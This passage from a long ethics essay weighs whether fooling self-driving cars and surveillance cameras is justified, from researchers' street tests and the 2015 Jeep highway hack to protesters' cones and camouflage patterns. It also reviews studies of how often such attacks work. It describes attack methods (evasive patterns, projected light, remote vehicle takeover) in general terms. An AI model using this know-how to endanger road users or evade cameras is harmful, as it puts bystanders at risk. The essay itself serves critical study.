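On the duty-based view, the criminals would be responsible for those ten injuries, but the team would be responsible for whatever its own test did. The team has a duty, on this view, not to endanger people who have not agreed, and the benefit to others does not release it from that duty. This is a better objection to the test than Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, because the projection would work just as well on an empty road, so the team is not using the drivers behind the car.

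One of those drivers could also object purely out of self-interest. The repair lowers her risk of injury by 1 in 100,000, but the test raises it by 1 in 10,000, which is ten times as much. Each of the hundred drivers behind the cars is therefore left at greater risk, even though the test benefits the city as a whole.

A defender of the test can reasonably reply that nobody knows who those hundred drivers will be before the team chooses its times and places. At that point each resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of them, so the test adds only 1 in 100 million to each resident's risk and removes 1 in 100,000. Every resident would have reason to agree in advance, but nobody has asked them. A city council or a road regulator could decide on their behalf, after hearing from people who doubt the team's figures. A team that goes ahead without such a decision is assuming that residents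 would agree, based on its own estimates of the risks.

The example also makes several assumptions that favour the test. Real researchers don't know that criminals will find a flaw or that the company will repair it, and they can often find somewhere safer. The dilemma arises only if a closed site wouldn't give the same result. Otherwise, both kinds of reasoning rule out testing on the street, because it would endanger people for nothing.

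### A Jeep on the highway

In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek argued that testing on the street had an added benefit, public attention. They attacked a car's computer network, not its perception system, and the car had a human driver. The case is still a good test of the principle because they did it on a public highway.

Two years earlier the pair had used laptops wired into two cars to jerk the steering wheel of one and disable the brakes of the other. By 2015 they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away, through the mobile connection of its Uconnect entertainment system. Andy Greenberg, a writer for *Wired*, agreed to drive one through St. Louis while they did it. In his account, quoted in KPBS's *The Ghost In The Car May Be A Hacker* (2015), he was driving at 70 miles per hour when the air vents blasted cold air, the radio blared and washer fluid covered the windscreen.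 Then the researchers cut the transmission, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl just as it reached a long overpass with no shoulder. Cars queued behind it, honking, and an 18-wheel lorry approached. Greenberg rolled down an exit ramp and regained control by restarting the engine. According to the *Wired* passage in Schneier's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015), he then found an empty lot, where the pair disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch.

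Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, collected reactions to the story a day after it appeared. One reader had apparently called the police. The security researcher Robert Graham answered that the risk was small and the benefits very large. Hackett thought the flaw mattered more than the stunt, but said a deserted car park or test track would have been safer. The journalist Kashmir Hill called the hack "a really, really dumb stunt" that might have killed bystanders.

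Miller and Valasek replied at a security conference two weeks later, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Jeep hackers* (2015). They said they had first tried the attack while driving the car themselves, and had kept the most dangerous parts, steering and braking, for the car park. They also insisted that only a public demonstration could have led to a recall. Valasek said nobody had cared when the television programme *60 Minutes* had earlier shown a reporter losing her brakes in a closed area.

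The dates partly support them. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, stated in a chronology for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that an outside firm's penetration test had revealed a potential vulnerability in January 2014. Miller and Valasek say they told the company about their own findings that October. The company offered a software update only days before the *Wired* story appeared on 21 July 2015, and left owners to install it or visit a dealer. The response was faster after the story. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) records that the mobile network closed the route into the cars on 22 July, and that Fiat Chrysler reported a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles the next day. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) cites a report that the company did so under government pressure. Dealers and owners had dealt with 38% of the vehicles by that October and 98.6% by July 2017, according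 to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

So publicity probably did what private warnings had not. It is much less clear that the demonstration had to take place on a highway to get that publicity. The regulator received the researchers' technical report on 20 July, the day before the story came out. Without the highway test, the story would still have described a flaw in a popular car that strangers could exploit from miles away, and the researchers were about to explain it to a large conference. One television item that drew little attention is weak evidence that a car-park demonstration would have done the same.

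The regulator's file listed no crashes or injuries. Kohno and colleagues distinguish between judging an act by what happened and judging it by what was likely to happen. The demonstration looks excellent by its results, since nobody got hurt and over a million vehicles became safer. Judging it by what was likely requires knowing the chance that a lorry would hit a nearly stationary Jeep, and neither side gave a figure for that. Greenberg had agreed to take part, but he could not agree on behalf of the lorry driver.

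### Whether good intentions help

Miller and Valasek meant to make cars safer, as do most people who test them. Philosophers discuss the moral weight of such intentions under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's account of killing in self-defence. The doctrine permits an act with a foreseen bad effect on four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
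3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Many versions add that the person must look for a less harmful way to achieve the same good.

The university team with the projector does fairly well, because it does not want a collision and would learn nothing more from one. But if it could have run the test on a closed site, its good intention does not justify the test, because it passed over a less harmful way to get the same knowledge.

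The Jeep demonstration is harder to classify. Miller said they wanted something that made "a good visual but wasn't actually dangerous". If so, they intended only the appearance of danger. But that appearance came from real traffic, and by Valasek's account a demonstration without traffic had failed to move anybody. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a version of the doctrine that treats harm as especially hard to justify when someone deliberately involves the victims because their involvement is useful. On that version, Miller and Valasek's demonstration is harder to justify because the honking drivers helped make the film convincing. The same would apply to a campaigner who stages a robotaxi failure at a busy junction for the cameras, but not to a researcher who would have preferred an empty road.

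Intention also separates a researcher from a robber who projects the same pattern at the same car, but the driver behind faces the same sudden stop in both cases. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued that intentions generally matter more to how we judge the person than to whether the act was permissible. If he is right, a sincere researcher who runs a dangerous street test deserves less blame than the robber but has no more right to project the pattern.

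### Everyone on the road imposes risk

Anyone who drives to work puts other people at risk without their agreement. A strict ban on imposing risk without consent would therefore rule out driving, and people who object to street tests have to explain how a test differs from ordinary driving.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but he accepts exceptions because social life would otherwise be impossible. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving more or less qualifies, because drivers endanger one another but all get to travel, under common rules and usually with insurance. Even learner drivers, who are more dangerous than most, qualify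 because nearly everyone can have a turn at learning and the state sets the terms.

Hansson's test shows why the projector experiment is wrong. The total benefit is enormous, but the hundred drivers are left worse off and are not part of any arrangement that gives them something in return. A public programme of street tests, with limits on speed and traffic and compensation for anyone hurt, might pass the test, but a researcher acting alone has no such programme.

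The weak point in Hansson's proposal is the word "system", because a researcher could argue that security research is itself a system of risk-taking that has made everybody's cars and computers safer. That argument has some merit, but a fair system needs rules that the people at risk can know about and challenge, and uninvited street testing has no such rules.

Some risks are also too small to require everyone's consent. *The Menlo Report* advises boards to compare the risks of a study with the risks of everyday life. A test that makes a robotaxi hesitate at walking pace in an empty street may endanger people no more than a badly parked van does. The principle therefore needs a threshold, but neither Hansson nor the principles from medicine give a number.

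The objection is also about fairness. Robotaxi companies have tested their cars on public roads for years without asking other road users for consent. If they may experiment on the public, it seems odd to forbid a researcher to check their work.

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argues that introducing a new technology is a social experiment, because some of its effects appear only once people use it. Since nobody can ask every affected person for consent, he proposed other conditions in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). They include having no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, containing the risks, expanding gradually, monitoring the results and being able to stop. He also asks for approval by democratically legitimate bodies, a say for the people affected, a chance for them to withdraw, and compensation or repair if something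 goes wrong.

A robotaxi company can meet some of these conditions. It monitors its cars, can take them off the road, and usually expands city by city. It does badly on others, since pedestrians cannot avoid their own streets and may have had little say in whether the company came. An uninvited tester does worse on nearly all of them. Nobody has approved the test, the tester cannot call off an emergency stop once the car has begun to brake, and an injured driver may never find out whom to ask for compensation. If the company's conduct falls short, the driver behind the robotaxi already has a complaint against the company, and an uninvited test gives her another without resolving the first.

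By the same reasoning, Waymo's permission is not enough when its own engineers attack one of its cars in traffic. A regulator that lets the company carry passengers through a city is not also agreeing to emergency stops that the company provokes on purpose. The engineers would need a closed site, or the approval of a public body that knew about the stops and had considered the risk to people on the road behind the car.

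## The case that fooling machines can be legitimate resistance

Engineers and uninvited researchers who provoke an emergency stop both hope the car will become harder to fool. Other people fool machines because they object to what the machines do to them, and they want the flaw to remain unfixed. For example, a demonstrator who wears a mask to defeat a face-recognition camera doesn't want to help the manufacturer fix it.

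### When the attacker is a protester

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, defend people who fool machine-learning systems to resist them, using face recognition as their example. They start from what the political scientist James C. Scott calls "legibility", the way states turn complicated local life into standard records that officials can read from a distance. Machine learning makes people legible on a huge scale, usually to institutions that already have power over them, such as police forces, employers and landlords. The systems spread too fast for democratic control, and the people they affect often cannot opt out. Clearview AI, which collects photographs from the internet to identify faces, required a picture of government identification from anyone who wanted to opt out.

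For people in that position, an attack may be one of the few ways to escape a system or to find out what it does. A photographer can alter pictures of a protest so that software does not detect the faces. Someone who suspects that a company trained a model on their photograph can probe the model for signs of it, which may help them decide whether to sue. An attack that extracts a secret credit-scoring model may be the only way to learn whether it relies on race. But a defence that lets a face-recognition system identify a masked bank robber also lets it identify a masked protester, because the system cannot distinguish between them.

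Albert and colleagues imagine an escalating contest between protesters and a state that uses face recognition. Protesters cover their faces, and the state buys software that recognises covered faces. The protesters turn to patterned clothing and then to specially printed glasses, and the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or their walk. Each of the state's fixes is sound security engineering, yet the protesters end up under closer surveillance than at the start. The scenario is hypothetical, though every technique in it exists. Albert and colleagues want companies to refuse to harden systems against protesters for authoritarian governments, but they concede that voluntary rules have not worked well against abuses of commercial spyware.

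The argument depends on the judgement that the system under attack should not be in use. If a government should not use face recognition on a peaceful crowd, then making the system more robust helps the government do wrong. It does not follow that robustness is bad in a system that people are right to want. Anyone who extends the argument to self-driving cars therefore has to explain why it is wrong for a car to detect the road.

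### What 91 papers took for granted

In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) report that researchers who study attacks seldom raise such doubts. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors to add a statement of their work's broader impact. The team picked out 91 accepted papers on attacks and defences. Of these, 88 had a statement, and at least two people read and classified each one. In 62 of the 88, the authors treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for. In 38, they treated attackers as bad and defenders as good. Only five statements discussed the ethics of doing the research. Some of the same critics have also found this neglect in physical tests.

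The result about robustness is the firmer one. Only 11 statements rejected the assumption and the readers could not classify another 15, so 85% of the classifiable statements made the assumption. The result about attackers is less certain because 42 statements took no clear position. The statements were also a new requirement, and 58 of them mainly repeated the paper's conclusions, so they may reflect the need to complete a submission form more than what authors believed.

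Only 36 statements named a specific use for the work, mostly self-driving cars and healthcare. The assumption is most reasonable in these fields, since hardly anybody gains when a car fails to recognise a stop sign. Researchers may have wrongly generalised from cars to surveillance cameras, and their critics could make the opposite mistake.

### Decoys and slower streets

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum wrote a general defence of such tactics in *Obfuscation* (2015). They define obfuscation as deliberately adding misleading or confusing information to interfere with surveillance. One example is TrackMeNot, a browser add-on Nissenbaum helped create, which sends decoy queries to search engines to make a user's real interests harder to pick out. They regard obfuscation as a tool for people who cannot refuse to be watched and do not know what the watcher will do with the data. They also take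 the objections seriously, including that it is dishonest, wastes resources and pollutes data that other people use.

The last objection is much more serious on a road, because a decoy that distorts a car's perception of the road may cause the car to hit someone, whereas decoy queries that distort a search company's profile of a user may lead the company to show worse advertisements.

Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues describe a kind of resistance that avoids this problem in *POTs* (2020), short for "protective optimization technologies". These are tools that let people change the effects of an automated system from outside, without the operator's cooperation. One of their two case studies concerns navigation apps that send through traffic into a small town to save drivers a few minutes. The app's designers count the drivers' time and ignore the residents' noise and danger. The town can respond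 by slowing its own streets. Let $T_{\text{in}}$ be the time a driver needs to cut through the town, $T_{\text{out}}$ the time to go round it, and $D$ the delay that the town adds. An app that looks for the fastest route will leave the town alone once

$$T_{\text{in}} + D > T_{\text{out}}.$$

If cutting through the town takes 12 minutes and going round takes 15, the planning problem is to add just over three minutes to the route through town at the least cost. This can also harm other people, since residents have to drive on the slower streets and the traffic may move to the next town.

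However, the streets really are slower, so the app isn't deceived. A speed bump also works openly, and residents can ask their council to remove it. A pattern that makes a robotaxi detect an obstacle on an empty road gives the car false information, and does so without that openness or accountability.

### A car has to see people to spare them

A pattern that hides a pedestrian from a surveillance camera keeps them from being recorded, but if it hides them from a robotaxi, they lose part of their protection against being run over. An operator using face recognition wants to know who the person is, while the car only has to detect that someone is there and which way they are moving. A pedestrian can reasonably object to being identified and still want cars to detect them.

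Unfortunately, the two are hard to separate. Software usually has to find a person in a picture before it can identify them, so an attack that hides the whole person prevents both. Defences are hard to separate too. Zheng and colleagues made detectors more resistant to printed patterns that hide pedestrians, including one designed for clothing. A carmaker could use that work to protect people crossing the road, and a police force could use it to find a demonstrator in a patterned shirt. Albert and colleagues' warning therefore applies to research on cars as well. It gives researchers a reason to care who else adopts their defences, but it doesn't justify leaving cars easy to fool.

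Robotaxis are also surveillance devices. They carry many cameras, and Stumpf notes that police in Denver have photographs and video of the man who threw eggs at Waymo's cars. Someone who resents being filmed by every passing robotaxi has a real grievance. But fooling the perception system is a poor response, because the cameras keep recording. The attack might make the footage harder to search by computer, while also making the car less able to avoid hitting the person being filmed.

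The complaint that companies brought these cars to shared streets without asking residents carries over much better from cameras to cars. It gives people a reason to want the cars stopped or removed, which is different from wanting them to drive without being able to see the road.

### A Toyota dressed to disappear

The noRecognition project, by Kansas City security specialist Bill Swearingen, is a hard case for this distinction. It generates patterns meant to stop surveillance software from noticing people and vehicles. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen wants people to be able to "opt out of being tracked", and he said he had felt uneasy at a protest because cameras might be following the participants.

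His target in August 2026 was a camera made by Flock, whose number-plate readers monitor roads across the United States. The worry about them has some basis. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) mentions officers who used the technology to stalk their wives, and police who detained a motoring journalist after a camera wrongly flagged his car as stolen.

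Swearingen's software paints a pattern, checks whether a detector still finds the object underneath, and adjusts the pattern if it does. He said that after about 31 million trials, it had produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. With Donut Media, a motoring channel on YouTube, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and had it driven past a Flock camera. He presented the project at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, and told a reporter, "We proved it was effective."

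The film of the test, as described in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras*, supports the more modest claim that the wrap beat one camera. The camera's software was over 90% confident that the bare Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen said it would not save a photograph if its confidence fell below 75%. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which kept the driver from seeing out of the side windows. That would make the car dangerous in traffic even if every other vehicle detected it perfectly.

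These accounts of the demonstration describe digital detectors and a roadside camera but no test on another car's perception system, so the fear that a robotaxi would fail to see the Yaris is a conjecture on this evidence. It has some support from *ACTIVE* (2023), in which Naufal Suryanto and colleagues designed a camouflage that covers a whole vehicle and makes standard detectors miss it. They tested it in simulation and on scale models. But a detector is only one part of a car's perception system. A wrap doesn't change the shape of the Yaris, so lidar should still receive echoes from it, and a tracker may keep following a vehicle that the detector loses for a few frames. A driver assistance system that relies on cameras has fewer backups.

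Swearingen's goal makes the risk harder to dismiss. He told Fast Company, in *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), that beating a single model was "a solved problem" for him, and that he was now looking for one pattern that works across many models. The closer he gets to a pattern that works on every detector, the less reason there is to expect cars' detectors to be an exception.

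Who bears the risk depends on what the pattern covers. Someone who crosses a road in a noRecognition sweatshirt mainly endangers themselves, which informed adults may choose to do, though a car that swerves late could hit someone else. A wrapped car also endangers the people in any vehicle that hits it. Anyone who wants to drive one should first test whether other cars can detect it, which is fairly easy on a closed site. The owner could park the wrapped car, approach it in a vehicle with driver assistance while someone alert is ready to brake, and repeat the test with a plain car. If the wrapped car is detected less reliably, that is reason enough to leave the wrap off, though passing the test would not show that every make of car can detect it.

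### Cones in San Francisco, eggs in Denver

In the summer of 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel found a way to stop robotaxis without machine learning. A traffic cone placed on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car until somebody took it off. The group spread the idea in a video and called for a week of such actions in July, when California's regulator was about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their paid services in San Francisco. The activists complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles and that residents had no say. City officials had made similar complaints, but the state controlled the permits.

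That August, a reporter for the American public broadcaster NPR watched two masked activists check that a car was empty, put a cone on it and leave on electric bikes. Waymo called the practice vandalism. The regulator approved the expansion anyway. In October the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The activists had been right to worry about safety, but there is little reason to think the cones contributed to the suspension.

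The Independent places these "safety activists" at the mild end of a series of attacks on Waymo's cars in the city, and a cheering mob that burned a car at the severe end.

A Denver man began trapping and egging Waymo's cars in September 2026, when the company opened its service in the city. Waymo's investigator reported seven of the roughly 30 attacks to the police, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The man fled after throwing the eggs. Waymo had to take the cars out of service temporarily and spend about $2,000 on cleaning, but it reported no permanent damage.

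Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the district attorney's office, at first said in a statement quoted by Tangermann, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." He then told another outlet that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to make the man stop. Sarnowski (2026) reports in *Why is a man egging Waymo taxis?* that prosecutors regarded the affair as a civil matter. On 3 December, the man had still not been identified or charged, and officials were looking into the matter.

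San Francisco prosecutors took a harder line when they could measure the damage in dollars. In August 2025 they charged a man with four counts of vandalism against Waymo's cars, three of them for damage above $400, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). They also asked a court to hold him until trial, arguing that he was a risk to public safety.

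Jablow's first statement concerns damage to property, which is a small part of what is wrong with trapping a car. Even if an egg does no damage, a car that cannot move may have a frightened passenger inside and a queue of traffic behind it. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder* describes an angry man who hated robots harassing people stuck in a Waymo. A human taxi driver might have driven away or argued with him. Whether such obstruction counts as some other legal offence does not settle whether it is morally wrong.

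### Would either count as civil disobedience?

People who break the law for a cause often appeal to the tradition of civil disobedience. Martin Luther King Jr., in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), wrote that someone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and accept the penalty. He also put negotiation before direct action. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. Protesters need not break the law they object to, and Rawls mentions traffic laws as ones they might break instead. He thought such protest was justified mainly against clear and serious injustice, after ordinary appeals had failed.

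The San Francisco activists do fairly well on publicity. They explained their cause, chose to act while a public body was deciding the matter, and told everybody how the trick worked. However, they hid their faces, so the public did not know who they were.

The activists also showed restraint. A cone does no damage, anyone can remove it, and checking for passengers shows concern for the people most at risk. But a car stalled in a traffic lane may hold up an ambulance, which was one of the activists' own complaints about robotaxis. A cone on an empty car at the kerb would have avoided this but attracted less attention.

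The activists rode away, so they fail the condition of accepting the penalty. Some philosophers would not hold that against them. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that covert or evasive lawbreaking can also be justified against serious injustice. Her argument is persuasive when secrecy is necessary, as it was for people who hid fugitives from slavery. But the activists would have lost only their comfort by giving their names, and a public trial might have brought them a larger audience.

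It is harder to say whether their cause was serious enough. An unwanted taxi service is a much smaller wrong than segregation, and Rawls had violations of basic liberties in mind. But the activists inconvenienced the public very little, and briefly delaying an empty car needs less justification than breaking a window or causing a sudden stop at speed. Residents also had a reasonable complaint about how the state had made the decision, since their own city could not refuse the cars.

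The Denver man's eggings do not look like civil disobedience. He acts on open streets in front of a dozen cameras, but he has announced no cause, and the public can only guess at one from his car's registration. He also flees rather than offering to accept a penalty. He shows some restraint, since eggs wash off, but boxing in a taxi can trap anyone inside. He may have a grievance about drivers' jobs, perhaps a good one, but until he states it, nobody can answer it and Waymo cannot know what would satisfy him.

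Swearingen's project is a different case. He gives his name and his reasons, but a person who merely hides from a camera wants to be left alone and does not need to persuade anyone. Hiding this way may not break any law. Its defence has to rest on privacy and show that it does not endanger other people.

### Why a protest cannot borrow a tester's excuse

A protest like the Denver man's has almost no value as a test. A test is justified by what it finds and by the repair that follows. By the time he traps his thirtieth robotaxi, everybody already knows that cones stop the cars, so the chance of finding an unknown flaw ($f$ in the inequality for test attacks) is practically zero. Waymo could change its software to ignore cones, but then its cars might drive into real roadworks.

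Fooling a self-driving car may have value as a message, but that value depends on a grievance and an audience, so a protester gains nothing by doing it on a closed site. A researcher needs neither, and can learn as much about the car's brakes there as on a crowded street.

They also want different outcomes. The tester tells the maker about a flaw so that the maker can fix it. Swearingen keeps his best patterns off the internet, Fast Company reports, so that camera operators cannot train their software on them. That is sensible for someone who helps people evade surveillance, but a researcher who kept a flaw in a car secret would leave passengers exposed to it.

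A campaigner who stages and films a robotaxi failure to influence a regulator may defend it as both evidence and protest, and then has to meet the standards of both. To count as evidence, the film must fairly represent how the car behaves. The protest must also be open about who staged it and must not put anyone in danger. A film that presents a provoked failure as an ordinary drive would not meet either standard.

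Protesters still have a duty not to endanger the driver behind. She has no part in their quarrel with Waymo, just as she had no part in the researcher's experiment, and a good cause does not entitle anyone to make the car in front of her brake hard. Protesters who respect that duty are left with actions such as putting a cone on an empty, stationary car. Adversarial attacks also suit them badly because they need the public to see their protest. Everybody can see a cone, but a sticker that looks innocent to people and that a computer misreads as a hazard carries no message for passers-by.

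## How much the attacks show about real cars

An attack meant as a test needs to produce results that apply to real cars. If fooling a research model doesn't show how a robotaxi would behave, the finding can't justify putting anyone at risk, and a carmaker has little reason to act on it. Researchers have argued since 2017 about how much their results show about real cars.

### Two early doubts

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving car would still recognise most altered signs. They printed altered stop signs, fixed them one at a time to an actual stop sign, and drove towards it in a car with a windscreen camera and an onboard detector. The detector rarely got a sign wrong. It labelled one a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. They concluded that a car could protect itself by using the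 label given in the majority of recent frames.

They also photographed small printed signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to stand in for full-size signs several metres away. At 0.5 metres, the detector found signs altered by one method 45% as often as clean ones. At 1.5 metres it found them 96% as often, but it found the clean signs in only 28% of the photographs, so there were few detections for the attack to prevent. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that distance makes the attack less effective.

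The larger weakness of *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Lu et al., 2017) was that it used attacks designed for image files. It left open whether a pattern could work from most distances and angles. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, published that December by three of the same four researchers (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), showed that one could. Its patterns fooled two standard detectors, on physical objects as well as in image files, although the alterations had to be large. The stop-sign stickers that became famous in 2018 also worked from many positions, but against a classifier rather than a detector. These results contradicted the first paper's title within a year. Its reasoning has held up better, because a car sees each sign many times and an attack has to work at the moments that matter.

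In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked whether real attackers would use the attacks that researchers study. They reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who could make only tiny changes to an image someone else had chosen. But someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them over. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubted that making a model resist tiny changes would improve it if it also became worse at reading ordinary signs.

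This is a strong objection to research that cites car crashes as a motivation but studies invisible changes to image files, and a weaker one to tests of stickers and projected light. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept that a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer and be easier to deny. People may also report a fallen sign, while a sign with a few stickers on it may stay up for months. Still, a tester who wants to justify a risk by pointing to criminals should be able to explain why a criminal would choose this attack instead of putting a bag over the sign.

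### Four cars on a car-park roof

The best evidence about cars on sale comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), who presented *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at NDSS, a leading security conference, in February 2025. They tested the driver-assistance feature that reads road signs through a camera and displays them to the driver. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. To protect the makers, they listed five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without revealing which one they had not tested.

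The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure with no other vehicles or people present. The team made sure nobody could see the altered signs from a public road. They drove on sunny afternoons at 5 miles per hour, the speed limit on the roof, and used a light meter to keep the lighting similar.

The researchers chose three published methods for hiding signs, each of which had already fooled models other than the one its inventors designed it on. They designed the patterns on two open research models. Two of the cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits, with one car doing both, which made five pairings of car and sign. The researchers tried each of the 30 combinations of method, model and pairing three times.

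The cars displayed the clean signs every time. The attacks failed completely in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three runs of the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One used the method behind the 2018 stickers, which had a reported rate of 18.9% against unfamiliar models. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never worked.

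An attack's success rate on research models is therefore a poor guide to its success on a commercial product, where it may work better or worse. Someone who relied on the published figures would have expected the wrong attack to work.

The study counted an attack as a success if the sign was missing from the display when the driver needed it. A person did the driving, so the experiment could not show whether any car would have run a stop sign. It also did not involve a self-driving car, which may have several kinds of sensor and a map that already contains the sign.

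Three runs is also a small sample. An attack that works one time in ten will fail three times in a row about 73% of the time, and a stop sign that disappears for one car in ten would be a serious danger. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed such uniform results. They add that three runs per sign took over two hours per car, and that thirty runs would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed. The 84 failed runs are good evidence that these attacks rarely work on these cars, but they are much weaker evidence about any single combination.

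The team also estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by the five listed brands, even the brand the team didn't test, so it is better read as a generous guess than as a minimum.

### Why the laboratory attacks failed

One likely reason is that the attackers could not inspect the carmakers' models. A pattern designed on a research model exploits that model's particular weaknesses, which a carmaker's model may not share.

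Wang, Xie and colleagues found another possible reason by testing the cars' memory. They parked a car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

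This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to make a false one appear. Suppose a car approaching a sign has $m$ separate chances to register it, and the attack succeeds on each with probability $p$. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^m.$$

If $p$ is one half and $m$ is five, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time but makes a false one appear about 97% of the time. A researcher who averaged over the frames would report 50% for both attacks.

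The team recalculated earlier results on this basis, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The 2018 method's success rate at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and the strongest method's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. A version of the strongest method that makes a false sign appear had a recalculated success rate of 87.6%.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because all six attacks that the team tried on the one car without it failed, and both successes were against a car that had it. The formula also treats each chance as independent. A pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next, so the real gap between hiding and appearing is likely to be smaller. The team describes memory as one potential major factor and leaves the causes partly open.

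More importantly for bystanders, the team tested the four cars only with attacks that hide a sign. Its analysis suggests that making a car see a false sign is easier, and the earlier studies it cites had tried this on very few commercial cars. The 28 failures are therefore reassuring about a self-driving car missing a stop sign, but not about one stopping for a sign that isn't there, which is the greater danger to the driver behind.

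### From a wrong label to a collision

Researchers have to test the rest of the car along with the perception model to learn how an attack affects the whole system, and in 2022 few did. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 53 papers and called the general lack of such tests an especially serious gap. They also ran attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that results against the model often contradicted results against the whole system.

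The best-known example of this gap is the simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which earlier attacks never made the car cross the stop line. But that result depended on how the simulated car tracked objects and braked. In the team's tests at 35 miles per hour with gentle braking, one of the earlier attacks made the car cross the line in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of one common driving program, and in 50% with those of another. With hard braking, the car never crossed the line under either setting. An attack that is harmless to one car may therefore be dangerous to another with the same detector.

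The simulated car did worse with pedestrians than with stop signs. The team tested it on a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a pattern that hides people from detectors. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average with the original pattern, and in about 82% with the team's improved one. The comparison did not include a plain shirt, so it doesn't show how many of those collisions the patterns caused. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that an attack on pedestrian detection is harmless because similar attacks on stop signs were.

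Small perception errors can also do more damage than they appear to. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a computer search that found errors in a perception system's output that looked benign by the usual measures of perception but made a simulated car's planner fail. A sticker or a projector might not be able to produce those errors on a road, but a company that checks only its detector's accuracy could miss them.

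An outsider may also be unable to keep a test safe. According to *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, making a car fail in a chosen way takes deeper knowledge of the system than attackers usually have. Without it, an attacker causes some error and observes what the car does. The same applies to an uninvited tester on a street. A tester who cannot predict whether the robotaxi will brake, swerve or carry on can only guess at the risk to nearby drivers.

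### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work comes closer to real driving, though it still rarely involves a self-driving car in service. In the most worrying study, from September 2026, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested depth-estimation software and two commercial stereo cameras. They made one camera place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too near. They also found the weakness in a model that combines stereo cameras with lidar, so adding a second kind of sensor does not always fix it.

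The half-second projection affected the whole driving system by triggering emergency braking, but the test used a driving framework rather than a robotaxi company's own system. The result gives any company that relies on stereo cameras good reason to check its own cars, though it does not show how often the projection would fool a particular robotaxi.

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. Of 59 attacks on object detection or on a vehicle's estimate of its own position, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines several sensors. Robotaxis normally combine sensors, so most of this work leaves out one of their main protections.

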